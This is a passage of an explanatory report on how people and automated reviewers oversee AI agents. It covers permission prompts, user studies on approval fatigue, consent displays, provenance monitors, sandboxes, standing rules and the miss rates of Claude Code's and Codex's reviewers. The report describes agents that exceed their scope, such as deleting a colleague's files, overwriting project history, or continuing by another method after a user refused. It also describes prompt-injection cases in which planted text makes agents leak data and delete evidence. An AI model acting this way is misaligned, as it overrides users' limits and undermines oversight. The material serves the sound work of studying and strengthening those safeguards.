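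A more direct check is to copy Anthropic's method. The shop could occasionally show Ana test requests that she ought to refuse, which would do nothing if approved, and count how many she refuses. It would have to tell her beforehand that such tests happen, and knowing this might make her more careful.

### What developers say about their own attention

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. They could choose more than one description of what they do:

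| How they handle requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| Look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that constant requests defeated the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Others blamed deadlines. These self-reports probably make people seem more careful than they are. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions.

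About three quarters of respondents also said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra rights more closely, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If that is true, people treat the few requests that matter more carefully than an average approval rate suggests. But developers can check a deletion more closely only if they recognise it, and commands such as `prisma migrate diff` don't look like deletions.

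Salerno and colleagues also warn software companies against treating repeated approval as a preference. If Ana approves 20 deletions in a row on a busy afternoon, she may want future deletions to run without her approval, or she may just be trying to finish her work.

### Whether people can judge what they read

Attention isn't enough if the person can't tell whether an action belongs to the task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with people who don't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands, which included 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action, each described in plain language:

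| Action outside the task | Approved |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% |

Overall, this group approved 40.3% of the actions outside the task and 94.1% of those the task required. Not every approval of an action outside the task was a mistake, because a traveller might want a call to confirm her flight. Approving the deletion is harder to defend, since it was permanent and nobody had asked for it.

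These people still did much better than Anthropic's testers, who approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. They had only 18 requests to answer, the requests were in ordinary words, and more than a third were outside the task. Any of these differences might explain the gap. They also answered quickly, in about eight seconds per request on average.

People find it much harder to notice that planted text has taken over an agent when no request describes the harmful action. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people use an AI assistant for ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. Each person did three of nine tasks, and the researchers had compromised the assistant in all nine. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed the ranking of candidates. In another, an email made the assistant leak private information and then delete the evidence.

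Among people who saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% later said they had noticed, or might have noticed, something unusual, and only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. A small reminder beside every answer raised the share who noticed something to 20.0%. Even an alert that interrupted people at the suspicious output raised it to only 25.0%. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the exact differences between the warnings are uncertain.

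The interrupting alert helped most when people could easily check the output. The share who noticed something rose from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter and from 9.8% to 50% for a web search. For travel bookings and email, which took more work to check, the share reached only 15%. Some people who missed the attack said the alerts had made them feel safer, because they took the alerts as a sign that the system was well protected.

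Li and colleagues also report that people with technical expertise noticed less often than others (6.8% against 9.6%). The gap is too small to show that expertise makes people worse at noticing, but it gives no reason to think expertise protects them. With a confirmation gate, Ana would have an easier task than the study's participants, because she would see an outgoing message before the program sends it.

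People do react to failures they can see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced errors. Participants readily caught faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed errors that passed the checks and remained highly confident. In earlier interviews, one person recalled that finding a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". A mistaken deletion gives no such signal beforehand, because the command to delete the wrong Jonas Weber runs without an error.

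### Why showing everything doesn't solve it

Showing people every step an agent took may not be enough for them to catch its errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, examined this in three studies of 12 people each. In the first, employees of a large technology company used an agent that displayed its plan, its actions and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, and participants complained that the record of steps was long and repetitive.

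The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Ana could make the same mistake after reading in a log that the assistant searched for matching names, compared the records and chose the one without orders. Those steps are sensible, but the two records may still belong to different people.

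A live view can add another distraction. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched agents use websites with manipulative designs, such as terms hidden further down the page. The screen showed the agent's written plan next to the website. Participants split their attention between the two and focused on what the agent was doing, which led them to overlook tricks on the page.

### Commands that don't show their effects

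Coding agents usually show too little information when they ask for approval. Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in production systems consist of a raw command on one line.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged or leaked files or had weaknesses that would allow it. Problems with user approval were one of the causes in 105 reports. In 80 of these, users had set the agent to run without asking, or approved everything. In 31, the approval prompt didn't contain enough information for users to make a decision. Six reports involved both problems.

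These complaints show how approval fails, but their numbers don't measure how often, because people rarely complain publicly about a prompt that worked. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a single word in a file. The prompt displayed a line of code that checked whether the file existed, changed the word, searched for the result and ignored any failure in the search. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file the agent can reach.

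Short commands can hide just as much. In another report, the prompt contained only `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever code is in that file. A developer could read the prompt carefully and still not know what she was approving.

Zhong and colleagues propose letting the command run but holding back its changes to files. The user can then review a list of files that the agent modified, deleted or renamed, and decide whether to keep the changes. This is a better question than whether to run the command, because a person who can't interpret a script can understand that it deleted her photographs. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. The changes from the other three stayed on hold for the user to accept or reject. Holding back changes doesn't help once the agent has read a password, so their system asks the user before the agent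 opens sensitive files.

### When every step is allowed but the result is not

Even an accurate description of the next action may leave out the reason to refuse it. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy individual invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor.

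The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file's name looks ordinary, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it. To notice the problem, they would need to know what the file contains, where its contents came from and what the user originally said.

Hossain and colleagues designed a display for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's instruction and shows the exact action, along with the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps. In the invoice case, it would show that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the auditor would receive it. The reviewer, not the display, decides whether this breaks the user's rule, and can open the records of the earlier steps.

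They compared four displays with 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, which gave 960 decisions:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's instruction and a log of all steps added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
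| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more of the relevant facts. The ledger contained the same facts as the log but connected them for the reader, and it is uncertain whether this helped. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People decided somewhat faster with the ledger than with the log, though both took at least twice as long as the short description.

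The ledger didn't help when a violation depended on how several steps were connected. People approved seven of 30 such requests with the log and seven of 30 with the ledger. The researchers suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a chain that passes through several files.

Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which gave them more reason to stay alert than Ana, who might see one unsafe request in a hundred. If the rates in the table still held for her, replacing the short description with the ledger would stop about three more unsafe actions in every 1,000 requests. It would also take her nearly five more hours and lead her to refuse about 58 more legitimate requests. The difference in legitimate approvals was small enough to be due to chance, but the extra time alone is a reason to reserve the ledger for actions that could do serious harm.

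### Letting the monitor block the action

The ledger relies on a monitor that records the agent's actions without using the agent's own account of them. Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor with no people involved, letting it block actions directly.

Whenever the agent creates a file, the monitor records every source that went into it. If z′ is the new file, z₁ to zₖ are its inputs, and L lists everything a file descends from, then

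L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The new file therefore inherits the whole history of its inputs, even if the agent renames or copies it several times. In the invoice case, a legitimate summary also comes from the raw rows, so the monitor has to check both the file's inputs and how the agent made it. It then classifies the pending action as allowed, a violation, or unknown if the records are incomplete. In the test, the gate blocked violations and unknowns.

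The researchers ran two small language models on tasks with planted text, and on similar tasks without it:

| Agent | Gate | Unsafe actions carried out, of 120 runs with planted text | Tasks completed, of 120 runs without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 52 | 104 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 6 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 58 | 110 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 | 106 |

The gate prevented nearly nine in ten unsafe actions without human input. No display in the user study achieved as large a reduction, although the two tests used different cases and can't be compared exactly. In a separate test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and classified six as unknown.

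It works less well if some tools don't report what they do. With incomplete records, it detected 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69, and the agents finished 76.7% of the harmless tasks because the gate blocked so many unknowns. Ana's shop can record its own assistant's steps but may have no record of what happens inside another company's service.

The monitor also needs a rule to check the action against. It can apply "summary totals only", but no recorded rule would settle whether two customers named Jonas Weber are the same person. Ana's time is better spent on that question than on tracing where a file came from.

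### What the display should contain

Ana's card for the duplicate record already showed both customers, the consequences of the deletion and whether the shop could undo it. A message with an attachment needs more. Suppose she asks the assistant to send the accountant this week's refund totals, and planted text leads it to include customer details. The card could look like this:

| Send 1 email with 1 attachment? | |
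|---|---|
| Your instruction | "Send the accountant this week's refund totals. No customer details." |
| Recipient | accountant@example.com |
| Attachment | refunds.csv, 214 rows |
| Source of the contents | Names, addresses and refunds from the customer table |
| Effect | The accountant receives 214 customers' names and addresses |
| Could not trace | 1 column, "notes" |
| Can the shop undo it? | No |

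Quoting Ana's instruction means she doesn't have to remember it, and makes its conflict with the next few lines hard to miss. The program should copy her words exactly, since a paraphrase by the assistant might leave out "No customer details". The program must take the source and effect from its own records, as on any trusted display.

A summary can also mislead. If the card left out the line about the untraced column, Ana might assume the program had checked everything. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that people may trust a confidently worded but wrong statement of the effect, and they want future studies to test whether reviewers catch one.

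She should be able to open the file from the card and see its first rows. The study by Li and colleagues suggests that interrupting people achieves little if checking takes a lot of work, and few people would search a long log to find out what `refunds.csv` contains. The card can link to the full log for the rare case that needs it.

The card also needs more than one way to refuse. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, Codex stopped asking and continued by another method. The developer couldn't tell whether the new method respected those refusals. Ana may want to reject this file but still send the totals, or she may want to stop the assistant from sending anything to the accountant. Separate buttons for "Not this file" and "Send nothing to this person" would let the gate enforce the refusal she meant.

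## Ways to ask people less often

A fuller card takes Ana longer to read, so it only works if few requests reach her. Developers have four main ways to reduce the number. Each replaces her decision about a single call with trust in something else:

| Method | What it trusts | New way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Standing permission | A decision Ana made earlier | The rule covers calls she never had in mind |
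| Approval of a plan | That the steps will match the plan | A step turns out differently, and nobody asks her again |
| Isolated environment | A barrier around the agent | Something valuable is inside the barrier or reachable from it |
| Automated reviewer | A model's judgment | The model approves a harmful call |

### Standing permissions

A standing permission is a rule, such as "always allow", that approves calls in advance. A user can write one in a settings file or create it by clicking a button on an approval prompt. The agent's software then runs any matching call without asking.

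A broader rule saves more prompts but carries more risk. A rule allowing `git commit` lets a coding agent record its changes to the code, while a rule allowing `python` lets it run any Python program, including one that deletes files or sends them to a stranger. Allowing `python` is therefore nearly the same as allowing every command.

Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules like the one for `python`. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether the 43% is a share of all users or only of those with rules, which would make it about 21% of all users. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts switched off.

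OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections turned off.

Software can suggest narrower approval rules. When a user of the coding agent OpenCode clicks "always allow", the program uses a list of about 130 entries to decide how much of the command to include in the rule, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026). For git it keeps two words, so a rule for `git commit` doesn't allow other git commands. Even a narrow rule can be dangerous in the wrong environment, as Bruno Lemos learned when a test command emptied a live table.

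Some limits can't be written as permission patterns, which match commands, file paths and web domains. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) gives the example of "never commit secrets", which patterns can't express because they don't inspect the content that the agent is about to save.

Standing permissions also accumulate. Wang and colleagues found that only two of the 21 products they examined let users narrow an agent's boundaries again. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). They found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to withdraw its access to a folder. A new session started without the access, but reopening an old one restored it. Ana's shop could avoid this by giving every rule an end date and listing her active rules on one page.

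Rules written in advance may not save people much work either. In Yan's experiment with people from outside the software industry, one group of 35 set four rules before supervising the agent's simulated day. Each person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, for sending or publishing, for deleting, and for reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|
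| Requests per person | 18 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing the rules | 142 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Actions outside the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 39.6% |

The difference in time could be due to chance. People chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so most of the decisions still came back to them. They then approved 67% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action individually. Only 15 of the 148 out-of-task actions that went through had run automatically under an "allow" rule.

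We can't tell from Yan's experiment why people with rules approved more. They may have felt protected because they had set the rules. Assignment to the groups was also not fully random, because Yan recruited some extra participants only for the group with rules.

### Approving a whole plan

Claude Code has a plan mode, in which the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan. It normally can't edit the project's code until the user approves the plan. That one decision can replace dozens of separate approvals, and users reject plans far more often than they reject requests for single actions.

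The user's answer to the approval prompt also determines how the agent is checked afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user can approve the plan and leave later actions to the automated reviewer, approve it and check each edit by hand, or keep planning. If the user started the session with the option to skip permission checks, the first option instead turns off further prompts. A developer who likes the plan may choose the first option without thinking about who will check whether the agent follows the plan.

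A plan in ordinary words leaves many details unspecified. Suppose Ana approves "refund today's complaints about damaged goods and remove duplicate records". That plan would allow the assistant to refund order 4417 even though the customer has already received a replacement, or to delete the record for one of the two Jonas Webers. Text planted in a message that the assistant reads after the approval could also change what it does.

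To make the plan enforceable, the shop can have the assistant list the exact orders, amounts and customer numbers for Ana to approve. The gate then allows only the listed calls and sends any others to her for approval. The assistant has to read the complaints before it writes the list, so planted text could influence it, but Ana would see the resulting refunds before any money left the shop. This avoids fewer requests when the work is unpredictable, because she has to decide on each change to the list.

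Wang and colleagues also suggest using the planning stage to clear up ambiguities. The software could look for gaps in the request and ask about them while the user is still thinking about the task. If Ana says at the start that the assistant may only delete records with no orders, her answer covers every later deletion.

### Isolated environments

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. The operating system or a separate machine enforces these limits, so they apply no matter what the model writes. By default, Codex can read files, change those in a chosen folder and run commands locally, but it can't use the network. It needs approval only to go beyond these limits.

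Most of a coding agent's work can stay inside a sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues counted 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 ran in the sandbox and 720 needed approval to leave it.

Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic points out that every new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring the network breaks the isolation. People may switch a sandbox off if it gets in the way too often. Also, not everything called a "sandbox" has a barrier enforced by the operating system. In OpenCode, the term means a separate working copy of the project's files.

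The barrier doesn't protect what is inside it. An agent can still ruin a day's unsaved work in its own folder, or find a database password there. An agent on an isolated machine may also have access to real accounts. ChatGPT's agent mode used a browser on a remote computer, which kept it away from the user's own files. But Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for that browser, and the agent opened Gmail without approval, though Gmail access required approval elsewhere in ChatGPT.

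For Ana's shop, isolation helps more with preparation than with the final step. The assistant could sort complaints and draft replies in an environment with no network access or credentials, using copies of only the relevant messages. A refund has to reach the real payment company, so it would still have to pass through the gate.

### Automated reviewers

Claude Code's automated reviewer runs in auto mode, which is now the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review.

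In Claude Code, reading files and editing files in the project normally skip the reviewer. Most other actions, such as shell commands and calls to outside services, go through up to two stages. The first is a fast check that tends towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the action before deciding. The software temporarily ignores broad standing permissions, such as one for `python`, because they would let dangerous commands bypass the check.

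The original reviewer received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into approving something. It left out the tool results because they might contain planted text. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent if they look like prompt injection. Without the results, the reviewer can't tell whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" found that ID in a list or made it up.

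In Anthropic's other tests, adding the explanations and results made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few facts from trusted sources, such as whether a code repository is public.

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for Codex's reviewer, describes a different choice:

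| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions other than reading and editing project files | Actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as leaving the sandbox |
| Tool results | Hidden from the reviewer | Relevant results included |
| Agent's explanations | Hidden from the reviewer | Visible messages included, hidden reasoning left out |
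| Repeated blocks | Return to manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Current turn stops after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent normally learns the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer approved all but seven of the 720 actions. The agent found another way in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Three interruptions instead of 720 is roughly the 200-fold reduction that Trębacz and colleagues report. When no user is present, Anthropic's March 2026 design ends the process after repeated blocks.

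Claude Code also has a set of actions that the reviewer should never approve, even if the user asks. The set covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and organizations can add other actions. To do any of these, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Codex lets a user approve a rejected action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

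### Why the error rates can't be compared

In March 2026, Anthropic published the reviewer's results. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

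Later that year, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, and its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a second set of Apollo's attacks, which Anthropic never received, the improved reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This is good evidence of real improvement, although neither figure can be compared with the 17% from March.

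Independent researchers found much higher rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code with 128 deliberately vague requests, such as cancelling the user's old computing jobs when other people's jobs had similar names. Of 142 changes outside the permitted scope, 81% went ahead. More than a third of these were edits to project files, which skip the reviewer, but the reviewer approved 70% of the changes it did check. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later reran the same requests on newer versions of three products.

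| Test | Harmful or out-of-scope actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code | 52 real cases of an agent going too far | 17% |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% |
| Anthropic with Apollo, Claude Code | Artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, Codex | Artificial cases of an agent going too far | 9.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, Codex | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% |
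| Ji and colleagues, Claude Code | 91 reviewed actions after vague requests | 70% |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | 24 actions after vague requests | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues, Codex | 84 actions after vague requests | 93% |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code | 35 actions after vague requests | 80% |

A miss rate depends on which actions are in the test. Suppose a reviewer misses 5% of obvious attacks and 70% of subtle ones. The same reviewer would miss 11.5% of attacks in a test with nine obvious attacks for every subtle one, and 63.5% if the proportions were reversed. This is why Ji and colleagues say their rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Even within Yang's test, the rates can't be used to rank the products, because each reviewer judged the actions that its own agent had proposed.

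The same caution applies to a test of planted text that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks succeeded against recent Claude models only 0.09% of the time even without a reviewer, so the reviewer could make little difference. Auto-review had a larger measured effect, cutting the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%. Willison (2026) welcomed the Claude result but wanted more independent confirmation.

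### What the reviewers didn't know

The vague requests in Yang's test show that a reviewer can't work out limits nobody has stated. In one, a user asked the agent to delete old files without saying whose. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but it chose a colleague's and the reviewer approved the deletion. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the study, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the results of the agent's tools.

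Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Missed before | Missed after | Permitted actions blocked before | Permitted actions blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stronger models didn't reliably have the same effect. With the original requests, a stronger model in Codex's reviewer missed 82 of 84 actions, up from 77. In Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and the software treated every refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another test, up from 23.

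The sentence stating the scope also helped the agents. When they repeated the tasks with it, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The researchers took these sentences from the benchmark's answers, so they were always complete and correct, which a busy clerk's would not be. Still, having Ana write "only my customers, and only records with no orders" once, before the assistant starts, seems a good use of her attention.

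Some misses remained even with clear instructions. When a command named a job only by its number, a reviewer without tool results often couldn't tell whose job it was. In a separate comparison across several models, showing the reviewer those results cut misses on such commands from 60% to 4%. Claude Code hides tool results from its reviewer, which protects it from text planted in them but also removes this information. The shop could avoid both problems by having trusted code look up who owns the record and give the reviewer only that fact.

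Codex sometimes approved actions that it had identified as unauthorized. In one run, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them. In nearly all of those 16 cases, its explanation mentioned that the effect was small or reversible. Anthropic had found a related problem in March. Its reviewer usually identified the danger in the actions it wrongly approved, but inferred too much permission from something the user had said. For example, it took "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

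### The flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how clearly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

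Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison is more realistic than an artificial test, but it isn't a fair trial of the two methods. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its rate would look lower even with the same amount of harm. The comparison supports the view that auto mode is no worse than ordinary manual approval, but it can't establish that switching modes cuts serious harm by more than half.

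### What products offer and what research adds

Wang and colleagues compared 59 research papers with 21 products they examined in April 2026. Most products let users set boundaries, approve actions or write rules. Eight papers studied letting users label which data the agent should trust, but no product offered this. No product checked every action against the user's original request either, a method Wang and colleagues call intent anchoring. This last finding is already dated, because Claude Code now defaults to auto mode, which compares actions with the user's request.

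Michael and Roesner examined 21 research systems and found three recurring aims, plus a fourth that few systems shared:

| Feature | Research systems with it |
|---|---|
| Little work for the user | 12 |
| Rules with a precise, formal definition | 11 |
| Enforcement by fixed code or the user's own decision | 12 |
| A clear way to change or withdraw permissions later | 6 |

No system achieved the first three together. MiniScope, one of these systems, calculates the smallest set of permissions that a task needs. Others predict permissions from the user's request, which saves effort but can reproduce any ambiguities in the request. The five commercial agents did better at letting people change permissions, but usually had them choose between frequent prompts and a reviewer that they couldn't inspect or adjust.

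Sometimes users couldn't tell whether a tool would ask before acting. In the Claude chatbot, Michael and Roesner set a tool to "Needs approval", yet Claude created an email draft without asking. The browser's records showed that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no way to make Claude ask every time.

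### Tireless reviewers and human responsibility

Part of the case for automated reviewers is that human review can decline or stop altogether. In Anthropic's experiment with testers, people's performance declined as sessions grew longer, while the automated reviewer's stayed flat. Many users had already stopped reviewing anything, since a quarter of sessions began with no approval prompts. For them, a reviewer that misses 17% of harmful actions is a large improvement over no review.

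Wang and colleagues object that a model guarding another model can share its weaknesses. Planted text might mislead both, whereas a rule that limits reading to one folder is applied the same way every time. Hiding tool results from the reviewer only partly answers this objection. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect such a system to ever offer firm guarantees.

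Their other main objection is that only the user knows what she wants, and a better model can't supply information that nobody gave it. The results with stronger reviewers support this. So does the example of the two Jonas Webers, because nothing in the shop's database shows whether they are the same person.

Fixed rules also have gaps, because somebody has to think of each one. Wang and colleagues cite a system in which a model wrote the rules and produced only 71% of those needed. The shop can use rules and a reviewer together. In Claude Code, a rule that denies an action applies in every mode, and a rule that requires asking still produces a prompt when the reviewer is on. Ana's shop could likewise refuse large refunds by rule, always ask her about deletions, and leave less serious calls to a reviewer.

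Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March it called auto mode arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully checks every action. Somebody at the organization using the tool also has to answer for the result, and an automated reviewer can't apologise to a customer or decide that a loss is worth risking.

That advice is only useful if the person does more than click. Anthropic's testers caught very few of the dangerous commands that the reviewer had let through. A developer who tries a migration on a copy and finds 22 empty tables learns something the reviewer didn't know. Ana does too if she calls Jonas Weber and asks whether both accounts are his.
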